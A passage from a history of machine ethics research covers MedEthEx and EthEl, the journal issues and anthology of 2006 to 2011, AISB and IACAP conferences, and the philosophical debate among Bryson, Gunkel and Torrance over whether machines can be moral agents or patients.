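In the antibiotic example, accepting the refusal gives H = −2 − 2 = −4, G = −4 and A = 2 − (−1) = 3. The top line is true, so the program recommends accepting, although the patient will probably die. Trying again reverses all the signs, and because A is then −3, none of the lines is true.

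Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would mean some avoidable harm or the loss of a large benefit. The rule also gave the accepted answers to the other fourteen cases.

The team had said that simple weights could not express how the duties relate to each other, and two rows of the table show why. If the duties have weights h, g and a, the antibiotic verdict requires 3a > 4h + 4g. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2h + 2g > 2a, and therefore 4h + 4g > 4a. Together these imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive. The problem comes partly from the scale, however. If respecting a fully autonomous decision had scored 8 instead of 2, ordinary weights could have reproduced all eighteen answers.

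Anderson and colleagues took the result as evidence that machines can help people to discover ethical principles, and the Andersons later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated this one before. The discovery was small, because the answers that confirmed the rule came from the same ethicists as the answers that produced it, and all eighteen would fit on a sheet of paper. The harder judgement is whether the refusal is autonomous, and somebody has to make it before the program can apply the rule. If a doctor regards the religious belief as an irrational fear, accepting the refusal scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2, A for trying again rises from −3 to −2, and MedEthEx recommends trying again. The program asks the user questions to help with such scores, but it can't check the answers.

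### From advice to action

Anderson and Anderson brought machine ethics to a wider AI readership in winter 2007 with an article in AAAI's *AI Magazine*. The article was invited, according to the biography on the podcast page *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*.

The article introduced EthEl, a program that reminds elderly people to take their medicine and applies the rule MedEthEx had learned. A doctor enters when the medicine is due, the most harm missing it could do, the most good taking it could do, and how many hours would pass before the harm occurred or the good was lost. EthEl recalculates the scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once that becomes preferable to staying silent, and if the patient ignores the reminder, it eventually notifies the doctor or another overseer. Notifying an overseer corresponds to trying again in the original dilemma, so under the same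 rule EthEl should never notify anyone about a pill with only a minor benefit.

MedEthEx leaves the decision to a person, while EthEl acts by itself. The Andersons said that EthEl minimally met Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, in a narrow domain. Three years later, *Robot Be Good*, their article in *Scientific American*, reported that they had programmed a robot to act on an ethical principle, which they believed nobody had done before.

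The 2007 article also reviewed other researchers' work for AI readers, most of it from the Arlington symposium, and described the problems with each approach. Users might expect a robot to behave better than the average person, which was a problem for one that learned its behaviour from the web. Guarini's neural network, which classified cases of killing and letting die, could not give reasons for its answers. McLaren's SIROCCO found relevant precedents but did worse than an ethics review board. There was no obvious reason for Powers's Kantian machine to reject a new maxim that contradicted those it had already accepted, except that the new one came later. The Andersons admitted that critics doubted whether a few scores per duty could represent a wider range of dilemmas.

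They answered a more general objection, that machines cannot be moral because they lack consciousness and free will. A machine might need those qualities to be held responsible for an action, they argued, but not to do the right thing and cite an acceptable principle for it. They thought a lack of feeling might even help, because people often lose control of their emotions. Allen and colleagues had left open in 2006 whether it would help, citing research on emotional intelligence that treats emotion as essential to rational behaviour.

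### *AI & Society* and *Philosophy Now*

Torrance, who had not written for the 2006 issue, edited the next one, *Ethics and artificial agents* (2008). It was the last number of the 22nd volume of *AI & Society* and contained eight pieces. *Special issue on ethics and artificial agents* (Torrance, 2008), a two-page editorial, opened the issue. At least four of the pieces were by people who had contributed to the Arlington symposium: one by Wallach, one by Wallach, Allen and Smit, one by Susan Leigh Anderson, and a long one by Torrance.

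The journal allowed longer papers than the magazine had. Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* ran to 27 pages and was what he called a much revised and expanded version of his symposium paper. It describes the organic view, which links sentience to moral agency through empathy, since a machine that cannot feel cannot reason with empathy. The view also holds that sentience and purpose depend on the way living things organise and maintain themselves. A cell, for instance, keeps rebuilding its own membrane, but a technician has to repair a broken robot.

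In *Machine ethics and the idea of a more-than-human moral world*, Torrance (2011) separates practical machine ethics, which covers machines such as care robots and advisers for doctors, from philosophical machine ethics, which concerns what moral status such machines could have.

In spring 2009 the magazine *Philosophy Now* introduced machine ethics to general readers with *Machine Morality*, a set of five articles by Wallach, Torrance, Moor, Powers and the Andersons, all of whom had contributed to the 2005 symposium.

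*The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach's editorial for the issue, divides machines by how well their designers can foresee the situations they will meet. If the designers can predict every situation, they can build in the right behaviour, and the machine has what Wallach calls operational morality. An example is a lift that will not close its doors on a passenger. If the designers can't predict every situation, the machine needs functional morality, meaning it must weigh moral considerations itself. Wallach also lists five names for the field, including "Friendly AI" and "roboethics", so after four years its researchers still had not settled on one.

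In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons again described the method behind MedEthEx. They explained that Susan Leigh Anderson had taken up machine ethics largely because a computer might find the decision procedure that Ross's theory lacked. They had modelled their approach on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher generalises from judgements about particular cases to a principle, tests it on further cases and revises it until it agrees with the judgements.

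### The 2011 anthology

Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' *Machine Ethics* in 2011. The book has 31 chapters and more than 500 pages. Its five parts cover the nature of the field, its importance, objections to it, ways of building ethical machines, and the future. At least thirteen chapters have an author who contributed to the 2005 symposium, and Susan Leigh Anderson wrote or co-wrote five.

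People from outside that group wrote the other chapters. The sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote about authenticity and digital companions, and the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. The editors gave such doubts plenty of space. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Introduction*, wrote that several contributors to the part on objections questioned whether machines can make ethical decisions at all, and that this "would seem to thwart the entire project".

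Many of the chapters were not new. The contents list that Anderson and Anderson drew up has five titles from their 2006 special issue, those of Moor, McLaren, Grau, Powers, and Allen, Wallach and Smit. Four more chapters have the titles of older works by other authors:

- Roger Clarke on Asimov's laws, from 1993 and 1994
- James Gips on "the ethical robot", from 1995
- Luciano Floridi on the morality of artificial agents, which he had published with J. W. Sanders in 2004
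- John Sullins on when a robot is a moral agent, from IRIE's *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), a special issue of an online journal of information ethics

At least ten of the 31 chapters had appeared before in some form, including Susan Leigh Anderson's chapter on Asimov, which had a new title. The real number is probably much higher, because the contents list does not mark reprints and some authors may have reworked older papers under new titles. Guarini's chapter, for example, is about neural networks and particularism, which he had also written about in 2005 and 2006.

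### Three papers and their later versions

Moor's symposium paper was called "The Nature and Importance of Machine Ethics". By 2006 he had added "Difficulty" to the title. Anderson and Anderson summarise the three difficulties he described: people do not understand ethics well enough, they do not understand how learning works, and computers lack common sense and knowledge of the world. By 2006 he had also merged two of his senses of machine ethics. The 2009 version presents the classification to general readers, and the 2011 chapter has the same title as the 2006 article.

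Wallach, Allen and Smit divided their material differently. Their paper on top-down and bottom-up approaches kept its title, apart from a British spelling, when it moved to *AI & Society*. For the anthology, the Andersons chose the broader *Why Machine Ethics?*, which made the case for the whole field. Wallach and Allen also expanded the ideas into a book, *Moral Machines*, with a chapter on top-down morality. They meant the book to guide engineers, but a reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* found that the chapter owed more to philosophy than to engineering.

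Susan Leigh Anderson's paper on Asimov also kept its title in *AI & Society*, where it appeared online a year before the printed issue. In the anthology, its two subjects have a chapter each. "Machine Metaethics" discusses whether people can make ethics computable and why they should start with machines that act as advisers. It argues that a machine's ethical theory can be incomplete, since the machine works in a limited area, but must be consistent. The other chapter is "The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a Basis for Machine Ethics". Its opening sentence in Anderson and Anderson (2011) is the 2008 version with a few words cut.

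| Symposium paper, 2005 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2011 anthology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moor, on the nature of machine ethics | *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, with "Difficulty" added | None | *Philosophy Now*, as "Four Kinds of Ethical Robots" | Same title as in 2006 |
| Wallach, Allen and Smit, on top-down and bottom-up approaches | *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a broader article, "Why Machine Ethics?" | *AI & Society*, same title as in 2005 | Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* | "Why Machine Ethics?" |
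| Susan Leigh Anderson, on Asimov's laws | None | *AI & Society*, same title as in 2005 | None | Two chapters with new titles |

### A small circle with a shared literature

As in most fields, researchers turned conference papers into articles, and each version had its own use. The magazine reached AI researchers, *AI & Society* gave philosophers space for a full argument, and *Philosophy Now* reached people who read neither. The anthology collected everything in one volume for students and libraries. But counting publications makes the field look larger than it was, because Moor's classification is counted four times between 2005 and 2011.

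The same people also tended to edit, write and advise. The Andersons organised the symposium, edited the 2006 issue and the anthology, and wrote for all three. Torrance edited an issue that included his own article, in which he thanked Allen, both Andersons, Bringsjord, Smit and Wallach for helpful discussions. He had also written for a 2004 volume that Smit, Wallach and Lasker edited, which had the same title as their Baden-Baden workshop. This overlap was hard to avoid with so few specialists. But authors in this literature were often citing friends when they cited each other, which makes their citations weaker evidence that a field had formed.

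The review of *Moral Machines* quotes Susan Leigh Anderson's article on Asimov from *AI & Society*. The 2011 anthology reprinted work on ethical robots that Clarke and Gips had written a decade or more before the first symposium, when the field did not yet have its name. A later anthology, *Machine ethics and robot ethics*, came out after the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on AI research. It begins with both parts of Clarke's article, followed by the paper in which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed their moral Turing test.

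## Symposia of the British AI society, AISB

Torrance, who edited the 2008 issue of *AI & Society*, also had long experience running symposia for the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB). The society, founded in 1964, is the largest AI society in Britain. Its annual convention hosted at least six meetings on ethics and machines between 2009 and 2016, and Torrance helped organise two of them.

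### A convention made of symposia

AISB selects the symposia for its convention, and the people who proposed each symposium choose its papers. Most symposia last a day or two. In its *Call for Symposia Proposals* for 2014, AISB asked for a title, a description of 300 to 1,000 words and some practical details. Proposers did not have to be members or to have organised a meeting before. They could apply until 22 August 2013 and would get an answer by 30 August. Each symposium's committee compiled an electronic file of its papers for the proceedings.

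A philosopher and an engineer could therefore organise a meeting together without first convincing the reviewers of a large AI conference that ethics belonged there. The society had few expenses to cover. In its 2025 call, AISB expects organisers and speakers to pay their own registration fees and suggests that organisers seek outside funding for keynote speakers.

Authors risked little by submitting to AISB symposia. For the 2012 *Machine Question* symposium, they first sent an abstract of 500 to 800 words and wrote a paper for the proceedings only if they were accepted, a procedure that suited both disciplines. The organisers of the 2009 symposium *Killer robots or friendly fridges* explained in their call that the copyright declaration was not exclusive, so authors could publish the same paper elsewhere.

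AISB's proceedings are hard to find partly because of the form in which they were published. The society's own list, *Convention Proceedings*, offers most years from 2006 on as large downloads (155 megabytes for 2010) and marks 2014 "not available". A citation database cannot easily extract one paper's title and authors from such a file. Curran Associates, a printer of conference proceedings, published *Adaptive & Emergent Behaviour & Complex Systems*, from the 2009 convention, on paper only in 2014. The University of Namur's repository holds the whole book of the Machine Question symposium, but files it under the title of one five-page poster paper, Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012), where people searching for the other sixteen papers are unlikely to look.

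### Early meetings, 2000 to 2011

AISB's 2000 convention included a symposium called "Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and (Quasi-)Human Rights", five years before the AAAI symposium in Arlington. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson contributed to it, proposing a league of people who build humanlike agents. The 2005 convention had symposia on machine consciousness, robot companions and programs that follow social norms, but none on machine ethics by name. AISB held a symposium on computing and philosophy in 2008. At a machine consciousness symposium in York in 2011, Torrance asked whether a super-intelligent AI would also have to be super-conscious.

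Ruth Aylett and Greg Michaelson of Heriot-Watt University chaired the symposium "Killer robots or friendly fridges" in Edinburgh in April 2009. They wanted to discuss how the public understands AI, given that people hope for helpful machines and fear murderous ones, while everyday machines still fail at simple tasks. Their suggested topics included privacy, gender, films and the legal status of AIs. They did not list how to make a machine behave ethically, so most of the programme would now count as AI ethics rather than machine ethics.

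The organisers of AISB's symposium *New Frontiers in Human-Robot Interaction* (2008) encouraged people with papers on ethics to send them to Aylett and Michaelson's symposium instead. The two meetings ran back to back, with the technical one first, so that people could attend both.

Aylett and Michaelson also edited *Killer robots or friendly fridges*, a special issue of AI and Society on the same theme. In the call for papers, they raised the page limit from six to sixteen, promised normal journal review and invited extended papers from the neighbouring symposia as well.

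### Three symposia in Birmingham

The joint congress in 2012 had three ethics symposia, of which "Moral Cognition and Theory of Mind" was the closest to the Arlington programme. Guarini and Paul Bello edited its proceedings, in which Wallach and Allen returned to the moral Turing test. Other authors wrote about moral emotions for autonomous agents and how software might reason about other minds.

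The second symposium concerned AI researchers themselves. Bernd Stahl, one of its chairs, complained in *Symposium on a Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that researchers had concentrated on whether artificial agents could be moral subjects and paid much less attention to their own responsibilities. The chairs' research project could fund case studies of ethical problems in AI design, which gave them a practical way to interest engineers.

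Bryson, Torrance and the philosopher David Gunkel organised the third symposium, "The Machine Question". Bryson and Gunkel had met in Chicago in 1986. Two decades later, he wrote to her about a book chapter, and they found that they disagreed about whether AI could be a moral subject. The symposium had thirteen papers and four posters, and the Andersons gave a keynote talk.

The organisers of the symposium *The Machine Question* asked whether a machine could be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly, or a moral patient, a being whose interests count in their own right. The first question in their call was what kind of moral claim a machine might have. Gunkel reused the title for a 2013 conference talk and wrote in the abstract that researchers in machine ethics had studied the decisions machines make and their consequences for people, but had not discussed machines' rights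 at length.

Some speakers still dealt with machines' behaviour. Rodger Kibble criticised the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software meant to stop a military drone from taking any lethal action that breaks the rules. He thought the formal version of the rules was unclear, and that Arkin had not supported his claim that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers.

### Bryson: do not build machines that deserve moral concern

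Bryson (2012), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, did not deny that a robot could be a moral patient. She argued that people should avoid making one. Her argument has five steps:

1. People make their ethical systems, which have developed along with our species and societies. Nobody can therefore work out a robot's proper place from first principles.
2. People also make robots. With an animal, we can only adjust our ethics to suit the creature, but with a robot we can adjust the creature too.
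3. Robots that deserved moral concern would cost people a good deal and bring them little except flattery.
4. Such robots could be worse off themselves, because they might suffer, fear extinction or have to compete with us.
5. Not building them harms nobody, since a robot that nobody has designed has no interests.

Bryson illustrated the first step with yeast. Some yeast cells spend energy making an enzyme that digests food outside the cell, which also feeds their neighbours. Other cells make less of it and feed off those that make more. Biologists had found that a mixed population uses the food most efficiently, and that the best mixture depends on the surroundings. Bryson wondered whether human societies might also need different amounts of "good" behaviour in war and in peace.

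Bryson then defined moral action so that it could apply to other species. An individual must have more than one possible action, its society must regard one of them as more beneficial, and the individual must be able to recognise that action and choose accordingly. Dogs and capuchin monkeys can meet this standard. Capuchins think that possession is ownership, and when Bryson once took back part of a visitor's sweater from one of them, the whole colony barked at her, including monkeys who had not seen what happened. She thought programmers could already make machines recognise and choose the more acceptable action, so the remaining question was whether they should make machines responsible for choosing.

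She answered that a designer who hands responsibility to a robot gives up their own. The owner of a car or dog that kills a child may be guilty of manslaughter, though not murder, and she asked why a robot should be different. This was one of the harms she had in mind in the third step. Citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in war when they should blame a politician. Customers might also spend money on a robot when their children or parents needed that money.

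Bryson answered two objections. The first was that people who mistreat humanlike robots will treat other people worse. She replied that designers should not make robots deceptively humanlike and should let users see how the robots work. The second was that useful intelligence may require pain and ambition, as it does in animals. She had seen no proof of this, and said that if someone proved it, society could stop and decide how much moral agency to allow.

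The fourth and fifth steps are less secure than they look. Bryson said she could stay agnostic about whether AI has conscious experience because designers can leave suffering out, as they already had with chess programs. But if we don't know what produces experience, we can't be sure we have left it out. Her advice is also for designers, and if one of them ignores it and builds a robot that suffers, the rest of us still have to decide how to treat the robot.

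### Gunkel: the tests for moral standing do not work

In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, Gunkel (2012) argued that people can no longer legitimately exclude machines from moral consideration. He examined the two usual tests for moral standing and concluded that both fail, for humans as well as for machines. He did not try to show that any machine thinks or feels.

The first test is for moral agency. Philosophers usually say that a moral agent must be a person, and that a person must be conscious. But they do not agree on what consciousness is, and nobody can observe it in anyone else. If we apply the test strictly, we cannot be certain that humans are moral agents.

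Animal rights philosophers prefer a different test, Jeremy Bentham's question "Can they suffer?" Gunkel found the same problem with this test. Simroid, a robot for training dentists, cries out when a student hurts it, but we cannot look inside either the robot or a human patient to check that the pain is real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that nobody can build a computer that feels pain because nobody has a coherent theory of what pain is. Proving that a machine can suffer would also be ethically difficult, because the only way to do it would be to build one and let it suffer.

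Gunkel concluded that we decide who has moral standing, rather than discovering this as a fact about others before choosing how to treat them. He held that we are responsible for that decision. He drew partly on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics comes before knowledge of what other beings are, and partly on Mark Coeckelbergh, another speaker in Birmingham, who thinks moral standing arises from social relations.

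One reply is that a test that fails to show whether a machine suffers gives us no more reason to include the machine than to exclude it. Gunkel partly accepted this, since he said he aimed to question how people decide such matters, not to collect evidence for admitting another kind of being. He also set a very high standard of proof. A vet cannot prove that a dog is in pain, but the dog's nerves and behaviour give good reason to think so, and there is no such evidence for a thermostat.

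Bryson and Gunkel both thought that people decide the moral status of machines and are responsible for the result. Bryson thought the decision was easy because people can still choose what to build. Gunkel thought that people had judged moral status badly before and should not trust the old criteria.

### Torrance: consciousness is a fact

Torrance (2012), in *The centrality of machine consciousness to machine ethics*, defended the view that Gunkel had attacked:

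1. A moral patient is a being that can benefit or suffer from what others do to it.
2. Only a conscious being can benefit or suffer in the relevant sense. A wooden table left out in the rain suffers damage, but it feels nothing.
3. Whether a being is conscious is a matter of fact, however hard it is to find out.
4. A machine's moral standing therefore depends on facts about the machine, and society can be wrong about them.

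The third step was in dispute. Coeckelbergh held that people's ideas about which beings are conscious depend on how they live with those beings, and may change as robots become part of society. Torrance compared consciousness with dark matter. Physicists may disagree about how to establish that dark matter exists, but its existence does not depend on their opinions.

Torrance also imagined a conference in 2112 at which robots debate whether humans are conscious. Some delegates say that there is no fact of the matter and that it depends on how robots and humans get along. He thought that most humans in the audience would object, and that those who did should accept that there is a fact of the matter about robots too.

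Torrance answered Gunkel's doubts about other minds by appealing to biology. He argued that consciousness must have causes in the body, and that because humans have similar bodies, it would be strange if only one of us were conscious. This argument works well for people and for any future creature that biologists build with humanlike nerves. Torrance was also nearly certain that the robots of 2012 felt nothing. He admitted that Coeckelbergh's view was strongest for machines that would fall between these cases, which would be socially fluent but have insides nothing like ours. The debate is mostly about these machines, and Torrance's biological argument helps least with them.

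Torrance's best argument was that people can be wrong about whether machines are conscious. If they wrongly believe that millions of machines are conscious, they may spend resources on needs that do not exist, which was also one of Bryson's worries. They may also allow suffering on an enormous scale because they wrongly believe that the machines feel nothing. Torrance asked how Coeckelbergh could explain either mistake if there was no fact behind the social attitude. One answer is that a society can criticise its own attitudes as cruel or inconsistent without knowing what a machine feels, but it still would not know whether the machine had been in pain.

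Torrance's position still has supporters. According to Sentience Institute's literature summary, *The moral consideration of artificial entities appendix*, Andreotta argued in 2020 that AIs should have rights only if they have a capacity for consciousness, and that this capacity matters more than superintelligence or human empathy for them.

### The journal issue of 2014

Gunkel and Bryson edited a special issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2014. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Machine Morality* (2014), they say that they chose the articles competitively from the symposium papers. Seven of the seventeen contributions became articles:

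| Author | Title in Birmingham, 2012 | Title in the journal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Torrance | The Centrality of Machine Consciousness to Machine Ethics | Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics |
| Johnny Søraker | Is There Continuity Between Man and Machine? | Continuities and discontinuities between humans, intelligent machines, and other entities |
| David Davenport | Moral Mechanisms (a poster) | Same title |
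| Mark Coeckelbergh | Who Cares about Robots? | The moral standing of machines |
| John Basl | Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet) | Same title |
| Erica Neely | Machines and the Moral Community | Same title |
| David Gunkel | A Vindication of the Rights of Machines | Same title |

The issue does not include Bryson's paper or Kibble's paper on drones. Journal readers therefore got Gunkel's and Torrance's sides of the debate but not Bryson's. Most of the articles are about what machines are or what people owe them.

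Neely (2014), in *Machines and the moral community*, argued that a machine that can form desires about its own existence has basic moral standing, and urged people to be generous in such cases. She included any autonomous intelligent machine, whereas Torrance would first ask whether it was conscious. Davenport (2014), in *Moral mechanisms*, was closer to the older questions of machine ethics. He thought morality concerns only the well-being of society, whatever its members are made of, and saw no reason why a machine would need biology to be a moral agent.

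In the Birmingham version of his paper, Søraker calls two kinds of thing continuous if we need the same levels of explanation to understand both. Suppose we need psychology to understand people but only physics and computation to understand a robot. That gap could close if scientists learned to explain people without psychology, which would seem to lower people to the level of machines, or if robots became so complex that we needed psychology to explain them too. Søraker adds that there are more ways to harm a being that requires more levels of explanation; a being that only physics describes, for example, cannot lose its dignity.

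### Care robots in London

In April 2014 Torrance and Coeckelbergh chaired *Machine Ethics in the Context of Medical and Care Agents*, a two-day AISB symposium at Goldsmiths, University of London. The call for papers covered the design and ethical training of machines that treat or look after people, patients' consent and privacy, whether a machine should ever outrank junior staff, and the moral status of the machines themselves.

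In *Machine ethics in the context of medical and care agents*, Coeckelbergh, Torrance and Van Wynsberghe (2014) introduced fifteen papers and thanked EUCogIII, an EU-funded research network, for financial support. The Andersons presented a way to base a healthcare robot's behaviour on principles and cases. Arkin wrote about robots that might reduce the stigma between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Amanda Sharkey and Natalie Wood asked whether Paro, a robot seal, demeans or helps its users. Heather Draper and colleagues had asked potential users about their values.

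Gunkel contributed a paper on caring for robotic caregivers, but most of the other papers were about patients, nurses and surgeons. Researchers were still working on the older topic of machines' behaviour alongside the newer one of their moral status, and a practical subject such as care brought the two together.

### The Principles of Robotics

In 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and one for arts and humanities, invited experts in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to a retreat on robot ethics. The participants wrote five rules and seven "high-level messages", which EPSRC put online in 2011 as the Principles of Robotics. The rules are for people who make and use robots, and they treat robots as tools and products. Neil McBride gave a paper at the 2012 congress on what he called the principles' "ethical gap".

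Tony Prescott of the University of Sheffield chaired a workshop on the Principles at AISB's Sheffield convention on 4 April 2016. Bryson and the roboticist Alan Winfield, who had helped to write the Principles, were on the organising committee. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that the organisers asked for commentaries on whether the Principles were correct, broad enough and useful in practice, and accepted all fourteen they received.

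The participants then voted on fourteen proposed changes or additions. Prescott and Szollosy report that nine passed, six of them with at least 67% support and one with 53%, but they don't give figures for the other two. They also report that several of the remaining proposals got between 33% and 47%. Everyone agreed that the Principles needed amending through a thorough and inclusive process.

Prescott, Winfield and colleagues published the drafts in *AISB 2016 symposium on the principles of robotics* (2016). After peer review and revision, all fourteen commentaries appeared in a two-part special issue of *Connection Science* in 2017. The editors added a later commentary by Noel Sharkey, Szollosy's *Rapporteur's report* (2017) on the discussions, and the full text of the Principles, which nobody had printed before. The special issue preserves almost everything the meeting produced, whereas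 the Birmingham editors selected the best work for their journal issue and kept fewer than half of their papers.

Bryson's *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017) explained the Principles from the perspective of a retreat participant. Szollosy thought, in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), that they had failed to last because the people who wrote them started without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. Prescott also wrote a commentary, *Robots are not just tools* (2017).

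The workshop had debated that point hotly, and it soon came up in politics. In early 2017, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee backed a report that might lead the law to treat some autonomous robots as "electronic persons". The Machine Question had therefore become a practical matter for people who wrote rules about robots. A legal person need not be a moral patient, however, since companies are legal persons and feel nothing.

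### Beyond the Machine Question

AISB returned to the subject at its Liverpool convention in April 2018 with the symposium *Assessing Agency, Moral and Otherwise: Beyond the Machine Question*. The symposium started from the view that questions about machine ethics and whether artefacts can be agents are "red herrings". Its aim was to find out what makes anything an agent, or a moral agent, whatever its origins.

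Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby had used the same phrase in Birmingham. They held that a moral agent must be alive in some sense, have a suitable body, belong to a moral community, be self-aware, have a concept of morality and be able to communicate its moral agency to others. They did not rule out artificial moral agents, because an agent need not have evolved naturally. They thought no existing machine came close to meeting these conditions, but that people should still take a moral stance towards some machines that fall short.

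The 2018 organisers asked for full papers of up to 5,000 words, with an abstract. AISB (2018) ran the symposium alongside others on public engagement and computational creativity. Antonio Chella spoke about memories for a robot, John Preston spoke about the moral relevance of machines, and Bryony Pierce asked whether agency and responsibility have any bearing on machine ethics.

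## Conferences on computing and philosophy and on robot ethics

The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) was AISB's partner at the 2012 congress. IACAP's *History* traces the association's conferences to a March 1986 workshop at Cleveland State University for people who wrote software for teaching philosophy. As more philosophers used computers in their research, the yearly meeting widened to cover everything computing might change in philosophy. The association ratified its constitution in 2004, a year before the Arlington symposium.

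IACAP lists at least one conference for every year from 1986 to 2012. For most of the 2000s it ran separate series in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, which it merged into one in 2011. Philosophers could therefore present unfinished work on machine ethics almost every year without waiting for a special symposium. Applying was also fairly easy. Most entries in the 2011 proceedings are abstracts of three or four pages, and IACAP asks for abstracts of up to 1,000 words for its 2026 conference in Kansas.

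In 2007, the European conference at the University of Twente added an eleventh track, on the philosophy and ethics of robotics. Its chair was Veruggio, who had also chaired the Sanremo symposium. The announcement on Mediamatic, a Dutch arts website, gave two reasons for the track: living with robots would bring users new psychological, ethical, social and economic problems, and designers faced growing responsibilities. Both reasons concern people rather than ethics programmed into robots. The Asia-Pacific conference in Tokyo in 2009 also had a roboethics track, according to Moral Machines (2009), the blog that Wallach and Allen named after their book. The organisers took abstracts and put the papers online.

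### Eight talks out of ninety

The first merged conference took place at Aarhus University in Denmark in July 2011. The proceedings, IACAP (2011), list 90 talks in ten tracks, and about eight of them were on machine ethics:

| Track | Talks | On machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous robots and artificial cognitive systems | 11 | 6 |
| Information ethics, robot ethics | 8 | 1 |
| Machines and mentality | 7 | 1 |
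| The other seven tracks | 64 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 8 |

This count is fairly generous, since it includes Arkin's talk on whether robots may deceive people and another on who is responsible for what a robot does. It leaves out Peter Asaro's talk on the right not to be killed by a machine and Shannon Vallor's on care robots, because they were about people's use of robots. Both were in the track with "robot ethics" in its name, where only one talk in eight was about machine ethics. Several people who had been at Arlington also came, but two of them, Guarini and Bringsjord, spoke about machines that understand minds or recognise themselves.

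Machine ethics had a much larger share of the keynotes, two out of five. Anthony Beavers, the association's new president, asked in his address whether ethics is computable. He started from an article in which the Andersons had quoted Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest", and wondered what would be lost through this honesty.

Kant held that if people ought to do something, they must be able to do it. Beavers added that they must also be able not to do it, since it makes no sense to praise or blame an agent that had no alternative. A machine that was a moral agent in Kant's sense would therefore have to be capable of acting immorally, and Beavers thought it would be wrong to build one. The alternative is a machine that can only behave well. But calling that machine moral would mean that morality no longer requires conscience or a sense of responsibility, and it might also change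 what "moral" means when applied to people. Beavers called this threat moral nihilism, though he left open whether a new definition of ethics might be overdue.

One answer is that people already call a guide dog good without concluding that humans can do without a conscience. But Beavers was thinking of a slower change, like the one Alan Turing predicted in 1950, when he said people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now largely speak that way.

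The other keynote speaker was John Sullins, who had won IACAP's award for outstanding research. He answered critics who said that machines could never have *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation requires. Sullins proposed a system, inspired by IBM's question-answering computer Watson, that would search documents for cases similar to the robot's situation and use them to reach a more nuanced decision. McLaren's SIROCCO had also retrieved old cases, but it left the decision to a person. Sullins's robot would act on what it found, so it would need to identify which similarities matter morally, and that ability is a large part of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

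Paul Bello and colleagues, writing about combat robots, thought it made little sense to blame a robot that lacked free choice, or at least the illusion of it. They proposed a set of tests for machines that might count as moral agents, focusing particularly on what a machine believes about how free its actions are. As with Turing's test for intelligence, a machine could pass without having anything like a human will.

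Gordon Briggs of Tufts University discussed the "responsibility gap", which arises when, for example, a hospital robot learns from the nurses on one ward to hurry and then knocks over a patient on another. Its programmers could not have predicted this, and blaming the robot seems wrong. Briggs argued that who is responsible depends on how the robot works and on what kind of responsibility we mean. He introduced "pedagogic responsibility" for the people who train a learning machine, because hardly any such machine teaches itself entirely. He wanted everyone who contributed to an action to bear the strongest kind of responsibility that could be justified. The nurses in this example would be responsible as the robot's teachers.

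### The computer ethics conferences

People who worked on computer ethics had two conference series of their own. Simon Rogerson and Terrell Bynum founded ETHICOMP in 1995, and Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE) began in 1997. *CEPE Conferences*, by the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), says that CEPE takes place about every two years, alternating between Europe and the United States. Participants at the 2000 conference voted to create INSEIT, which lists Deborah Johnson as its first president, from 2001, and Moor as president in 2006. Johnson denied that computers could be moral agents, while Moor urged researchers to build machines that reason explicitly about ethics.

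Both series devoted much time to that disagreement. At CEPE in 2001, Floridi and Sanders presented an early version of their paper on the morality of artificial agents. They argued that a program is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state unprompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. In their view, it is also a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, whether or not it has a mind. Johnson later objected that a computer system's behaviour always depends on the intentions of the people who design and use it.

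The 2007 ETHICOMP conference in Tokyo included papers on computer crime, the digital divide and Japanese convenience stores, as well as one by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia on a common-sense ethic for software agents. Ganascia was then using logics that allow exceptions, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. With such a logic, a program can treat lying as wrong but still permit a lie that saves somebody's life.

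At the same conference, Kenneth Himma asked what an artificial agent would need to be a moral agent. He argued that the usual conditions, such as acting freely and knowing right from wrong, all presuppose consciousness. Floridi and Sanders would reply that he was describing a person rather than an agent. The dispute matters most when something goes wrong. On their view, we can say that a program acted badly, and switch it off or correct it, without deciding whether it also deserves blame.

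*‘The Machine Made Me Do It!’*, an abstract on the same university website as the ETHICOMP list, discusses the legal side of the question. Traditionally, the law places responsibility for a computer system somewhere between its user, vendor and designer. The abstract suggests that AI was beginning to weaken this arrangement, partly through affective computing (systems that recognise or imitate emotion).

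Authors apply to CEPE with an abstract too, and the best papers may later appear in a journal. Taddeo and Buchanan (2015) edited a selection from the 2013 conference for *Philosophy & Technology*, which had printed the Birmingham papers on machine morality a year before. The selection came out in early 2015, well over a year after the conference.

### Philosophy and Theory of AI

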